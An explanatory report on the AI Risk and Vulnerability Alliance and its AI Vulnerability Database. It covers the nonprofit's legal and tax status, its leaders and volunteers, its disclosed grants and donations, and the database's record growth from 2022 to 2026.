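# The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance: its people, governance and funding

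## What is the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, and what is its legal form?

The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA) is a small nonprofit in the United States. Its main work is the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a free public record of ways artificial intelligence systems fail. The people who do that work are mostly volunteers, and AVID's *Community* page describes them as "engineers, hackers, and researchers".

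ARVA and AVID are easy to confuse because the same few people speak for both. ARVA is the legal body, which can hold money, sign agreements and join a government consortium. It runs AVID, a project consisting of a website, a database and a scheme for classifying failures. In *ARVA Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment*, Carol Anderson, one of AVID's leaders, called ARVA "the parent organization of AVID". AVID is the older of the two, having begun as a volunteer project in 2022, while ARVA first appears in the record in April 2023.

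Their stated aims also differ a little. AVID aims to build a taxonomy (a classification) of harms in security, ethics and performance, store detailed evidence under each heading, and test models and datasets for particular harms. ARVA describes its aim in terms of the people AI affects. Blili-Hamelin, Anderson and colleagues wrote in *ARVA Announces Support for Open Letter on Voluntary Safe Harbor Protections* that ARVA wants communities to have the power to find and reduce "the harmful flaws in AI systems that affect them". The open letter asked AI companies to protect outside researchers who test their systems in good faith and who otherwise risk a suspended account or a lawsuit.

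Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (AVAR)* (2025), an entry in a civic technology directory, quotes a shorter mission statement, in which ARVA seeks to "empower communities to recognize, diagnose, and manage vulnerabilities in AI that affects them". (The directory gets the acronym wrong, in the title and elsewhere.) In Brown Institute's *AVID*, a funder's description of the database project, practitioners rather than communities are to recognise, diagnose and manage the risks. AVID thus began as a tool for people who build AI systems, while ARVA also claims to act for the people those systems affect.

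### Reports and vulnerabilities

In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, AVID also applies the word to failures that nobody intended, such as a demographic bias in a dataset or a model whose output changes sharply when the input changes slightly. This makes AVID's scope broader than that of MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of deliberate attacks on AI systems. The AI Incident Database collects failures of AI systems already in use, whereas AVID also tries to record reproducible evidence about particular models and datasets.

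AVID keeps two kinds of record, reports and vulnerabilities. As AVID's *Database* page defines them, a report captures one concrete occurrence of a failure, with its evidence, and a vulnerability captures a failure mode that recurs. For example, the vulnerability AVID-2022-V001 is gender bias in bert-base-uncased, a Google language model that fills in missing words. AVID (2022) published it on 23 December 2022 and linked two reports to it. AVID-2022-R0003 describes a single test in which the model filled in missing pronouns in sentences that mentioned a profession. AVID (2022) recorded that the pronouns it supplied showed significant bias on WinoBias, a dataset for measuring gender stereotypes about occupations. AVID-2022-R0001 records bias in the same model on the HONEST metric, which measures how often a model completes a sentence with something hurtful.

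(The same example appears in OECD's *AI Vulnerability Database*, an entry in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, but with AVID-2022-R0002 as the second report. That is a slip: R0002 concerns another model, xlm-roberta-base.)

AVID ranks its four types of report by how much quantitative evidence they contain. An issue is based on one or a few samples and an advisory on several incidents, and both are judged qualitatively. A measurement adds data and a metric. A detection is a measurement that crosses a threshold or passes a statistical test. The two bert-base-uncased reports are detections, while AVID-2023-R0002, about ChatGPT crediting papers to the wrong authors, is an issue.

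The definitions have changed since the beginning. In *Introducing AVID v0.1*, Majumdar compared a vulnerability to an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE), the standard public list of software security flaws, and defined a report as one example of a particular vulnerability. Every report therefore had to belong to a vulnerability. Under the current definitions, a report can stand alone, and AVID has added only reports since the 2026 rebuild of its database. In *What's New in AVID*, Majumdar attributed this to the field's lack of agreement on what an AI vulnerability is.

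The early records did not keep strictly to the distinction either. AVID-2022-V005 covers the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and AVID-2022-V008 covers a security robot that ended up in a fountain. Each is a single event and would be a report under the current definitions. Both also look very much like entries for the AI Incident Database, whose work McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, describes as "curating AI harm events". AVID's description of itself separates the two databases more clearly than its older entries do.

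### From volunteer project to nonprofit

Kotti Sasikanth, then a master's student in Jodhpur, India, wrote the first announcement, *Hello World!*. He introduced AVID as a place "by the community, for the community" and invited readers to join its chat server, but did not mention ARVA. The post is undated, but 2022 is a safe inference because the post presents AVID as new, the five oldest reports in the database are dated 9 November 2022, and Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Vulnerability Database (AVID)* gives 2022 as the founding year.

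What followed is known mainly from AVID's blog review of 2023. Over the 2022 holidays, a small group wrote the code for the first version of the website, compiled the first reports and vulnerabilities, and turned several months of discussion into a taxonomy. Some of the testing must have been done earlier, because the reports are dated November. Version 0.1 went live in January 2023. Subho Majumdar, one of AVID's founders, announced it with 13 vulnerabilities and 5 reports, and promised that the database would "expand quickly". If the five reports are the five that still have 2022 numbers, all of them were tests of language models for social bias.

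The group then held a community workshop in February and another at the Mozilla Festival in March. The review's single line for April 2023 reads, "ARVA is recognized as a United States nonprofit organization".

ARVA soon began to act under its own name. On 12 June 2023 it answered a request for comments on AI accountability from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the federal agency that advises the President on telecommunications policy. Anderson, Majumdar, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and Nathan Butters represented ARVA and addressed two of the agency's 34 questions. They mainly argued that AI needs a standard way of naming flaws and a central public place to look them up, as computer security already has. They also wanted such a database to have an adjudication process that outsiders can hold to account. In February 2024 the federal standards institute, NIST,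 named ARVA among the first members of its AI Safety Institute Consortium (NIST, 2024). AVID is not listed separately among the NTIA response's signatories or in NIST's list, which fits the division of labour in which the project does the work and the nonprofit deals with the government.

### What happened in April 2023

The line about April 2023 could refer to incorporation or to tax exemption, which can happen months apart. Incorporation creates a new legal body when a state government accepts its founding document. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, can then decide that the body is exempt from income tax.

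The wording suggests that the recognition came from the IRS. The agency uses the term "recognition" for what it grants to a charity, and a "United States" nonprofit sounds federal, whereas ordinary nonprofit corporations are formed under state law. But this is weak evidence, since it rests on one line in a blog's list of achievements. An organization can be a "nonprofit" without being exempt from federal tax, and volunteers could easily have used the same words after receiving a certificate from a state office. What ARVA has published about its founding does not settle the question, because the review gives no state of incorporation, taxpayer number or date for an IRS letter.

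If April 2023 was the date of the IRS decision, ARVA is older than that, perhaps by several months, because an organization must exist before it can apply for tax exemption. If it was the date of incorporation, the exemption came later, on a date ARVA has not disclosed. The difference matters less to donors, because an exemption is normally backdated to the day of formation if the organization applies within 27 months.

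Official records would settle the matter. A state's register of corporations shows when each one was formed. The IRS's *Exempt Organizations Business Master File Extract (EO BMF)* (2026) is a cumulative list of exempt organizations, updated monthly and divided by region and state, that normally gives the month of each ruling. No entry for ARVA has been found in an official register, but this is weak evidence because a small organization may file under a variant of its name or from a founder's home address. Asking ARVA would be simpler, since federal law requires an exempt charity to show its application and the IRS's letter to anyone who asks.

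For now, the only evidence of ARVA's tax status comes from ARVA itself. Majumdar's 2026 post describes it as "a U.S. 501(c)(3) nonprofit", after the section of the tax code that covers charities. Data & Society's *Borhane Blili-Hamelin*, a research institute's profile of an ARVA officer, calls ARVA "the nonprofit home" of AVID, but such profiles usually draw on what their subjects supply. Membership of the NIST consortium shows that a federal agency dealt with ARVA as an organisation, but not that ARVA is a charity, since Amazon and Bank of America are also members. These gaps are no reason to doubt the claim, which is specific, public and easy for an official to check, but they leave the date and terms of the exemption unknown.

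### What 501(c)(3) status involves

The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA) says it is a 501(c)(3) charity, a status that carries several duties and typically makes gifts tax-deductible. Many nonprofits don't have this status. The AI Alliance, an unrelated group, runs both a 501(c)(3) body for charitable and scientific work and a 501(c)(6) trade association, which promotes its members' common business interests and cannot offer donors a tax deduction.

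A 501(c)(3) organization must have an exempt purpose. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, an entry in a public database of nonprofits, lists such purposes, including educational, charitable and scientific work and testing for public safety. A free database of AI failures easily fits under education or science. But the IRS's *Determination Letter 202422013* (2024) refused exemption to a group that held AI competitions and did related open-source work, because the group did not primarily further charitable, educational or scientific ends. The refusal relied partly on *Better Business Bureau v. United States*, a 1945 Supreme Court case under which one substantial non-exempt purpose disqualifies a group, however many exempt purposes it has. A body like ARVA therefore has to make sure that its database serves the public first and that any benefit to the companies that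 employ its volunteers remains incidental.

The rule against distributing profit follows from the same idea. A charity may take in more than it spends and pay reasonable wages, but it has no shareholders and may not pass its surplus to the people who control it. If it closes, its remaining assets must go to another charitable or public purpose. So nobody owns ARVA, and its founders could not sell it and keep the proceeds. A charity may deal with insiders within limits, but larger filers must declare these dealings. ProPublica's *Child Safety Network Inc*, an entry on a different charity, explains that they include loans, grants and business transactions with officers, their relatives and the firms they control.

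A charity also may not support candidates, and lobbying for or against legislation may not be a substantial part of its work. ARVA's comments to the NTIA do not come close to breaking these rules, because the NTIA is part of the executive branch and was gathering opinions when, as Anderson noted, no draft policy existed.

In return, the charity pays no income tax on money from its charitable work, and American donors who itemise their deductions can deduct their gifts from taxable income. It must also report to the IRS every year. Larger charities file the full Form 990, a public document that sets out income, spending and the names of those in charge. Partnership on AI's *Form 990* (2026), for the tax year 2024, is marked "Open to Public Inspection" on its first page. Charities with receipts normally of $50,000 a year or less may instead file Form 990-N, a short electronic notice that confirms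 the charity still exists and names a principal officer but contains no accounts. A charity that files nothing for three years in a row automatically loses its exemption. A charity of ARVA's size could therefore meet all its federal reporting duties while giving the public almost no financial figures.

The board is responsible for these duties. State law requires its members, the directors, to take reasonable care in overseeing the organisation and to put its interests ahead of their own. They appoint officers to run it day to day, and one person may be both a director and an officer. Directors and officers need not work on AVID, and someone can lead work on the database for years, and receive public credit for it, without holding a legal position in ARVA.

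## Who runs ARVA, and who does the work?

Subho Majumdar helped found AVID and has announced its main releases since January 2023, but no known document names him as a director or officer of ARVA. His *Curriculum Vitae*, which runs to early 2025 and includes committee posts elsewhere, mentions neither ARVA nor AVID. The public record is too thin to tell whether he has a seat on the board.

Nearly everything on record about ARVA's legal roles comes from AVID's blog review of 2023, published around the end of that year. The author notes list Nathan Butters and Brian Pendleton as founding directors and Borhane Blili-Hamelin as an officer, without specifying the office. In the same post, AVID thanked Rumman Chowdhury and Kush Varshney, two prominent researchers in responsible AI, for their guidance as board members. If the founding directors still had their seats, the board then had at least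 four members. AVID also thanked three "AVID leads": Jekaterina Novikova, Will Pearce and Carol Anderson, a former NVIDIA data scientist.

Two other sources agree with the review. A contributor's note to a 2023 journal article lists Butters as a founding director, and an undated Data & Society profile lists Blili-Hamelin as an officer. Butters and Blili-Hamelin probably supplied these details themselves.

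No current list of ARVA's directors was found. The nearest substitute is a May 2026 copy of AVID's *Community* page, which lists a "leadership team" of Anderson, Blili-Hamelin, Butters, Majumdar, Novikova and Pendleton. Chowdhury and Varshney are missing, but this is weak evidence that they have left, because the page covers the project's team and not the nonprofit's board. Pearce's absence is stronger evidence, since he used to lead work on the project itself. How many directors ARVA has, how it chooses them and how long they serve are unknown.

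The dates of people's work give some idea of who is still active. Majumdar announced the rebuild of the database in March 2026. *FLARE-AI* (2026), by Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, presents a shared system for reporting AI flaws and lists Butters as a co-author affiliated with ARVA. Pendleton's latest dated work is *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), by Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta. The latest work found for anyone else dates from 2024 or earlier, though some volunteers may still be reviewing submissions without a byline.

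| Person | Role at the end of 2023 | On AVID's leadership page, May 2026 | Latest dated work or mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nathan Butters | Founding director of ARVA | Yes | June 2026 |
| Brian Pendleton | Founding director of ARVA | Yes | July 2025 |
| Borhane Blili-Hamelin | Officer of ARVA | Yes | 2024 |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Board member of ARVA | No | 2023 |
| Kush Varshney | Board member of ARVA | No | 2023 |
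| Subho Majumdar | Founder of AVID | Yes | March 2026 |
| Carol Anderson | AVID lead | Yes | 2024 |
| Jekaterina Novikova | AVID lead | Yes | 2024 |
| Will Pearce | AVID lead | No | 2023 |

### Majumdar, Butters and Blili-Hamelin

Majumdar is a statistician with a doctorate from the University of Minnesota. He did research at AT&T Labs and the software company Splunk, and was working at the streaming service Twitch when AVID released its first version. In 2023 he co-founded Vijil, which, according to his website, *Subho Majumdar, PhD*, helps companies build and run AI agents that people can trust. He also co-wrote a book on trustworthy machine learning and a paper on garak, an open-source scanner that tests language models for known weaknesses. Much of his contribution to AVID is similarly practical, including links between the database and tools engineers already use.

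His fullest statement on AI failures is the 2025 paper with Pendleton and Abhishek Gupta of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. It is about red teaming, which in AI usually means testing a system by trying to make it fail. Majumdar and colleagues argue that the practice has narrowed to finding flaws in individual models, whereas many failures come from decisions made before anyone writes code, or from the way a model, its users and its surroundings interact. They want lawyers, ethicists and managers to join engineers in questioning a system at seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. At the first stage, the team should ask whether the problem needs AI at all. They consider the exercise "merely performative" unless the organisation tracks the findings and acts on them, though it need not fix every risk.

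That argument applies to AVID too, because many of its records are tests of single models, like the pronoun test on bert-base-uncased. The 2026 rebuild partly addressed it. Majumdar wrote that many consequential failures now happen at the level of the whole system, and he added records of security flaws in AI applications and developer tools. But he also added more scans of individual models.

Butters was a product manager at Tableau, a data-visualisation company owned by Salesforce, and by the end of 2023 he was a senior product manager at Salesforce. There he supported the teams building its Trust Layer and worked to keep their products in line with the company's AI principles. According to his author note in AVID's review, he wants to use "his proximity to power" to support people in the Global South. His other public views are hard to separate from those of his co-authors.

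ARVA's 2023 response to the NTIA is the most detailed of these joint statements. In Anderson's summary, a person who finds a flaw should tell the company before the public if there is evidence the company will take the report seriously and fix the problem. Anyone who wants to publish without warning the company should go through an adjudicating body. The same body would inform the people affected, help developers fix the flaw or choose a safer system, and bring people together to contest how AI is used. This position is cautious, because a researcher facing an unresponsive company would need the approval, or at least the advice, of a body that did not yet exist.

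Blili-Hamelin has a doctorate in philosophy from Columbia University and is a senior consultant at BABL AI, a firm that audits algorithms. He is also an affiliate of Data & Society. His contributor page at Tech Policy Press lists him as AVID's taxonomy lead, and at ARVA he works on standards for finding and disclosing flaws. He led a project in a Mozilla Festival working group on trustworthy AI, which may help explain why AVID held one of its first workshops there.

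Of the three, Blili-Hamelin has written most directly about scrutiny by outsiders. In their 2024 announcement supporting safe harbour protections, he and his colleagues argued that ARVA cannot achieve its aims without outside oversight of AI by journalists, civil society and researchers. They also thought that voluntary protections could both shield researchers from legal action and help companies develop the ability to act on outside reports. This argument is optimistic, because the companies with the most to hide have the least reason to offer such protections.

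He also questions whether tests of AI can be neutral. According to Data & Society, he studies ways to make benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) more explicit about the values behind them and more open to competing values. If he is right, a database of AI failures also depends on its editors' judgement of what counts as a failure, so the choice of editors matters a good deal.

### How volunteers contribute

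The easiest way to join AVID is through its server on Discord, a group-chat service. Volunteers can then help audit open-source models and datasets, build evaluation tools or suggest changes to the taxonomy. The server follows the code of conduct of AI Village, a community of hackers and AI researchers.

People can submit a record in two main ways. Anyone who has seen an AI system fail can fill in AVID's Vulnerability Reporting Form, and the team reviews the report and adds it to the database, crediting the sender. People comfortable with code can instead open a pull request on GitHub, the code-sharing site where AVID keeps its records. A pull request is a proposed change that the project's maintainers can accept or reject.

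Longpre and colleagues compared AVID's form with 11 other reporting systems. The form had six required fields and 13 to 19 in total, compared with 53 for MITRE ATLAS, and it accepted reports about any company's AI. Like eight of the other systems, it did not allow anonymous reports, so an employee might hesitate to use it to report a flaw in their own company's product. They also found no process at AVID for sharing reports with affected companies or other bodies, whereas eight of the 12 systems had one. This fits poorly with ARVA's advice to the NTIA that the affected company should usually be told first.

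AVID's report form is fairly short, but Majumdar wrote in 2026 that almost all early submitters had found it a pain to fill in so many fields. He introduced a tool that drafts a report from a single web address. Other tools draft reports from test results. The guide *Reporting hits* explains that garak's users can generate AVID reports automatically, and in *AVID Announces Integration with Giskard Scan*, Dora and Majumdar describe a similar function in the testing software of Giskard, the company where Matteo Dora works. These tools save submitters time, but somebody at AVID still has to check the reports.

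For larger jobs, AVID has organised volunteers into groups. A taxonomy working group started in July 2023. That December, "builders Cohort 2" began work on the database, the interface other programs use to read it, and a separate interface for editors. The name implies an earlier cohort, but AVID's review does not describe one or give the size of either cohort.

AVID's group on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets, has 13 members. This is one of the few headcounts available. The group's page lists five of the six people on the leadership team, all but Pendleton, as well as Leon Derczynski, the first author of the garak paper. Thirteen is a poor estimate of the number of volunteers, because people can be active on Discord without joining the group, and some members may do no work.

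### Events and policy work

In 2023 the volunteers spent much of their time on work outside the database. In June they answered the NTIA and worked with Hugging Face, UNICEF and Northwestern University to run two workshops at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. In August AVID was a community partner in the Generative Red Team event at DEF CON 31, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Members of the public at the event tried to make language models misbehave. The White House supported the event, and AVID called it the largest AI red-teaming event ever. Blili-Hamelin coordinated AVID's part.

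The group came away thinking that red teaming was not enough. AVID and Data & Society released a policy brief on the subject in October, and Data & Society's profile of Blili-Hamelin lists *AI Red-Teaming is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* among other work. Majumdar and Pendleton reached a similar view two years later from the engineering side. AVID planned to take red teaming to the US Capitol in January 2024.

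The safe harbour letter took up more of the volunteers' time in 2024. Blili-Hamelin helped write the letter and its accompanying research paper, and he and six colleagues announced ARVA's support.

AVID had expected to use ARVA's place in the AI Safety Institute Consortium to help NIST develop ways of measuring AI safety and trustworthiness, but no account of what ARVA contributed has been found. The consortium is now called the NIST AI Consortium, and ARVA is not on the list of members that NIST updated on 20 October 2026. It is unclear when or why ARVA left. Its absence is weak evidence about the organisation's health, because Hugging Face, Data & Society and BABL AI were also on NIST's first list and are missing from the new one.

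More recently, members of the group have contributed to other people's projects. Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations about FLARE-AI, their reporting system. Three of the experts came from ARVA or AVID, more than from any other organisation outside the universities. FLARE-AI lets someone send one report to several companies and databases at once, and its reports are compatible with AVID's format. If many people adopt it, AVID could receive far more reports without having to find them itself, though its volunteers would have more to review.

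### Outside employment and conflicts of interest

The best-documented people at ARVA have all worked at companies that build, test or audit AI. This helps a small nonprofit because it gets their expertise without paying consultants' fees. A product manager knows how a failure looks from inside a company, and an auditor knows what evidence will withstand scrutiny.

Even so, their employers may have an interest in what AVID records. Salesforce sells AI products that could appear in the database. BABL AI's clients could also appear there, possibly for systems that BABL AI had audited. Vijil, by contrast, is in the business of making AI agents reliable, so a public list of their failures helps show customers why they need its service. Vijil announced in April 2026 that its new chief scientist would direct research on making agents reliable, secure and safe, particularly for regulated industries.

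A month earlier, Majumdar had narrowed AVID's scope to general-purpose AI and presented the new version as a database for "the Age of AI Agents". This focus overlaps with Vijil's market, but by 2026 much of the industry was working on agents, and a database without them would have been out of date whoever ran it.

The sources of AVID's reports raise a similar issue. The 2026 release included failures reported by the security companies Wiz and Mindgard, which stand to gain publicity when a public database records their findings. It also included results from garak, the scanner Majumdar has written about with its developers. The likelier problem with scanner results is coverage, because a database filled by scanners will mostly contain failures that scanners can detect and may never include harms that take months of interviews to establish.

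No evidence has emerged that anyone's job has influenced an entry in AVID. The leaders have different employers, and no single company seems to dominate the team, which gives some protection against such influence. But readers have to take the entries' independence largely on trust. AVID's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its *Community* page and the 2026 announcement contain no conflict-of-interest policy, and none has turned up elsewhere, though ARVA may have one it has not published.

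The same documents contain no editorial policy. Submitters learn that "the AVID team" will review their reports, but not who makes the decision, what criteria apply or how a company could challenge an entry about its product. This falls short of the accountable process that ARVA recommended to the NTIA. A grant-funded project of 2023–24 was supposed to design a community-led process. The second builders cohort started work on software for editors, but ARVA would still need rules on who may make which decisions.

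GitHub makes up for some of this by keeping a public history of each change to a record. But if the team declines a report submitted through the form, outsiders have no obvious way to find out, so a conflict of interest would be hardest to detect there. ARVA could solve most of the problem with little effort by publishing its reasons for declining reports and asking reviewers to step aside when a report concerns their employer, a client or a competitor.

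## Who has paid for ARVA, and how much is known?

ARVA has disclosed three sources of money, all in 2023: a grant from a journalism institute, a philanthropic group's funding for joint research, and donations from the public. Neither ARVA nor its funders have published the amounts, and no later grant or sponsor is known. In a thank-you post at the end of 2023, AVID called itself "a purely grassroots effort with no deep pockets backing us". The same post listed the grant and the research funding, so both were probably modest, though the post is weaker evidence than financial accounts would be.

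### The Magic Grant

The Brown Institute for Media Innovation, run by Columbia's journalism school and Stanford's engineering school, gives Magic Grants to projects that combine media and technology. It made twelve grants for 2023–24, including one to AVID's project. Others went to an archive of floods in California, a database of political repression in Russia and a tool for editing motion graphics.

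The institute named only Blili-Hamelin as a recipient for the AVID project. AVID listed the award among its own achievements for May 2023, but Blili-Hamelin's author note in the same post calls him the recipient. It is therefore unclear whether the money went to him or to ARVA. If it went to him, ARVA may never have received a grant in its own name.

The proposal started from the complaint that calls for "community participation" in AI often give practitioners little help with hard decisions or are too specific to be useful elsewhere. AVID would develop its rules and categories with the communities concerned. The table compares the proposal's aims with what followed.

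| Aim of the grant | What followed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Community-led editorial process | Volunteers began building software for editors in December 2023 | No published process |
| Community-led taxonomy of AI failures | A working group started in July 2023, and a "Taxonomy Library" appeared in 2026 | Partial, with little evidence of the community's role |
| Governance structure that enables participation | Nothing found | No evidence of delivery |
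| Participatory workshops | Two at the FAccT conference in June 2023 | Some, probably planned before the award |
| User studies | Nothing found about AVID's own users | No evidence of delivery |

The taxonomy is the hardest of these to judge. AVID originally sorted every record under its own headings of security, ethics and performance. In 2026 Majumdar made that scheme one of several in a library, so that an organisation can apply its own risk categories to the same records. He argued that no single taxonomy covers everything that can go wrong, and that a security team and a policy team need different ones. The library differs from the solution in the proposal, and Majumdar did not connect it with the grant, but it may well serve outside groups better than a single negotiated taxonomy would have.

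AVID's workshops in February and March 2023 came before the award, so they cannot have resulted from it. The two at FAccT took place a month after the award but were probably accepted before it, since conferences usually choose their workshops well in advance. The grant may still have helped pay for them.

The missing editorial process is the most awkward gap, because ARVA recommended one to the NTIA only a month after the award. The Brown Institute's project page repeats the proposal but reports no results. Some of the work may have happened in meetings and unpublished drafts. Without knowing the size of the grant, outsiders cannot tell whether it achieved much for its cost.

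### Omidyar Network and the red-teaming research

The second award came in June 2023 from Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group started by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam. According to AVID, the award funded joint research with Data & Society on red teaming. AVID did not state the amount or how the two organisations divided it.

As part of this work, researchers from both organisations went to the DEF CON event in August 2023, where more than 2,200 people tried to make eight language models fail at 21 set challenges. Judges accepted about half of the submissions. In *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, Friedler, Singh and colleagues (2023) concluded that red teaming suits well-defined flaws, such as revealing a hidden credit card number, but works badly where people disagree about what counts as a failure, as they do about fairness.

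The main report, *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), followed in February 2025. It drew on 26 interviews and on observation at three public events. Its main criticism was that such events let the public test finished systems but give it no direct say in systems still under development. The interviews it cites run from August 2023 to May 2024. Three of the seven authors, Blili-Hamelin, Anderson and Beth Duckles, are listed under ARVA's name.

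ARVA therefore did a good part of the research, but it may not have received any of the money. In joint projects, the larger partner often holds the grant and pays the others, and Data & Society is the larger of the two. AVID's list of organisations it thanked for 2023 includes the Brown Institute and Data & Society but not Omidyar Network. This is only weak evidence that Data & Society held the grant, because the list was of collaborators, and AVID may not have counted Omidyar Network as one. Even a payment to Blili-Hamelin would not show whether ARVA received money, since he was an affiliate of Data & Society as well as an officer of ARVA.

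The MacArthur Foundation is another funder linked to the same report. Its *Red-Teaming for Public Interest AI* describes Data & Society as a MacArthur grantee and ARVA as a partner in the research. This is evidence that MacArthur funded Data & Society, but not that it funded ARVA or necessarily this project.

Whoever held the Omidyar money, its stated purpose was research on red teaming. Nothing suggests that it paid for running AVID.

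### Donations through Open Collective

At the end of 2023, AVID asked readers to donate to ARVA through Open Collective, a website where groups raise and spend money in public view. It promised to make all contributions public, anonymously if the donor preferred. The money would help run events, pay membership fees (probably for ARVA to belong to other bodies) and support researchers and engineers on particular projects. The plan to support researchers and engineers suggests that ARVA hoped to pay some of its contributors.

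An Open Collective page normally shows a group's balance and each payment, so it would be the best public source on ARVA's finances. No such page has been found for ARVA, so its balance, spending and number of donors, if any, are unknown.

It is also unclear who held any donations. Many groups on the site are not legal entities and rely on a fiscal host, an organisation that receives and pays out money for them. Open Collective Foundation, a charity and one of the largest American hosts, closed in 2024, though the site continued. If the foundation was ARVA's host, ARVA had to spend its balance or move it elsewhere that year. But ARVA was already a nonprofit when it made the appeal and could have held the money itself, in which case the closure would have made little difference.

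The appeal for donations may have lapsed since. The May 2026 copy of the *Community* page lists several ways to help, but donating is not one of them. Majumdar's March 2026 announcement of the rebuilt database also contains no appeal for donations and names no sponsor.

### Support other than cash

Much of what AVID depends on probably costs ARVA little or nothing. The largest contribution is the volunteers' time. There is no public information on whether any of them work on AVID during hours their employers pay for, so some companies may be supporting the database without appearing as sponsors.

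AVID also gets data and software from others. The 277 reports that Majumdar announced in 2026 drew on security digests by a group called Mileva, a public collection of flaws in the agent software OpenClaw, and results from others' testing tools, including garak and Inspect AI. In his post, Majumdar does not mention any payments between AVID and these sources, or say who paid for the computing time behind the test results, which is a real expense when the tests cover many models.

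Universities have helped too. In *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*, Lam, Pan and colleagues announced a prototype that guides ordinary users through an audit of an AI system. It came from Stanford research already described in a 2022 paper. ARVA and the Stanford researchers launched the tool publicly on Hugging Face, which also hosts AVID's group page. Hugging Face offers free hosting for public projects, but ARVA has not disclosed the terms of its hosting there.

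This kind of support makes ARVA's finances a poor measure of its activity. American charities do not count donated labour as revenue on their tax returns, so ARVA could report almost no income in a year when its volunteers worked thousands of hours. It could also report a large income in a year when it spent most of the money on one conference.

### What tax returns could show

The detail in any return ARVA filed would depend on its size. The $50,000 limit for filing only the short notice, Form 990-N, is higher for new organisations, at $75,000 in the first year and an average of $60,000 a year until they are three years old. Above these limits, a charity with receipts under $200,000 and assets under $500,000 can file a shortened return, Form 990-EZ. Larger ones file the full Form 990. Both longer forms give total income and spending, but the public copies generally leave out donors' names.

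Web searches for ARVA's full name found no tax return and no taxpayer number. ARVA may file only the short notice, Form 990-N, in which case ProPublica would leave it out of its nonprofit database. It may also file under a variant of its name, or not file at all. The IRS's online search tool includes the short notices and could help show which explanation is right. Until a filing appears, there is no basis for estimating ARVA's budget, or even for saying that its receipts are below $50,000.

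The funders' returns may be more useful than ARVA's. A private foundation must list each grant it pays, with the recipient and amount, on a public return called Form 990-PF. Omidyar Network includes a private foundation, whose return for 2023 or 2024 might show whether it paid Data & Society, ARVA or both. Payments from Omidyar Network's investment company would not appear there. The Magic Grant would be harder to trace if it went to Blili-Hamelin personally, because a university reports its grants to individuals only as totals.

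### What similar projects received

Grants to comparable projects give some idea of what funders were willing to pay. In March 2023 the Mozilla Foundation (2023) chose eight open-source projects that were building tools for auditing AI and gave each up to $50,000. None of the eight was ARVA's, which may be partly because ARVA was not recognized as a nonprofit until a month later. It is not known whether AVID applied. One award went to the Responsible AI Collaborative, the nonprofit that runs the AI Incident Database, to turn the database's records into risk checklists that any auditor could use.

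The Collaborative has also received a much larger grant, of $550,000, from the Waking Up Foundation, a family foundation whose president is the writer Sam Harris. The grant was for maintaining the AI Incident Database, and ARVA has disclosed no dedicated funding for that kind of work. The amount comes from websites that compile tax data. Granted AI's *Waking Up Foundation* dates the grant to 2022, while GrantExec's *Waking Up Foundation* lists it under 2023.

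The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Cause IQ's *Responsible AI Collaborative* had recorded the grant by August 2023, and the foundation's return for 2023 did not reach the IRS until November 2024. Granted AI's *Responsible Ai Collaborative* lists the grant twice, but this looks like a duplicate. The site's total for the foundation's giving in 2022, $3.6 million, is also about double the $1.785 million that GrantExec gives for the same set of grants. The primary record would be the foundation's return for 2022, which Cause IQ's *Waking Up Foundation* lists as received by the IRS on 23 June 2023. The $550,000 figure currently comes from the compilers' copies, which probably share a source and so do not confirm one another.

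A smaller grant is easier to confirm because the funder announced it. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, recommended $100,000 for the Collaborative, also to maintain the incident database. With Mozilla's award, that brings the Collaborative's known grants to between $650,000 and $700,000. The Collaborative has also received help in kind. The AI Incident Database lists four engineers at the Digital Safety Research Institute, which gives the project "substantial support".

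None of this appears in the Collaborative's own accounts. Its 2023 return shows no revenue, spending or employees because a fiscal sponsor, the Players Philanthropy Fund, reports the expenses instead. Likewise, if ARVA used a fiscal host for its donations, a return showing no revenue would not prove that it had no money. The Collaborative's website does link to its Form 990 and its application for tax exemption. ARVA could do the same, and its application would also show when it was founded.

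Even with these grants, the incident database has no steady income. In January 2026 McGregor wrote that it had always worked on a tight budget and that its hosting costs had jumped the month before, when traffic exceeded its servers' free capacity. He doubted that philanthropy was well suited to maintaining a project, and was looking for sponsors among companies that sell risk and compliance services.

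## Has a lack of money held the database back?

A lack of money has probably held the database back, because it left AVID short of people with time to choose, write and check records, which money could have paid for. AVID added almost nothing between the spring of 2023 and the start of 2025, even though ARVA received its only known grants in that period. Early in 2026 the number of reports rose more than twentyfold with no known new funding, because AVID began importing records in bulk, so it could evidently publish many records without money.

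### Growth since 2022

Every record's identifier includes a year, so the database's listing gives a rough history. On 23 March 2026, AVID listed 740 reports and 39 vulnerabilities.

| Year in identifier | Reports | Vulnerabilities | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5 | 12 | Bias tests of language models, known incidents |
| 2023 | 3 | 27 | Attacks on AI systems, known incidents, ChatGPT failures |
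| 2024 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 2025 | 25 | 0 | Benchmark results for four models |
| 2026, to 23 March | 707 | 0 | Scanner results for six models |

The gap between reports is longer than one year. The last report from 2023 is dated 26 March, and the next in sequence is dated 17 January 2025. AVID probably stopped adding vulnerabilities in the spring of 2023 too, since the last one describes the same ChatGPT failure as that March report. At the end of 2023, AVID said it would "continue to enrich our database" during 2024.

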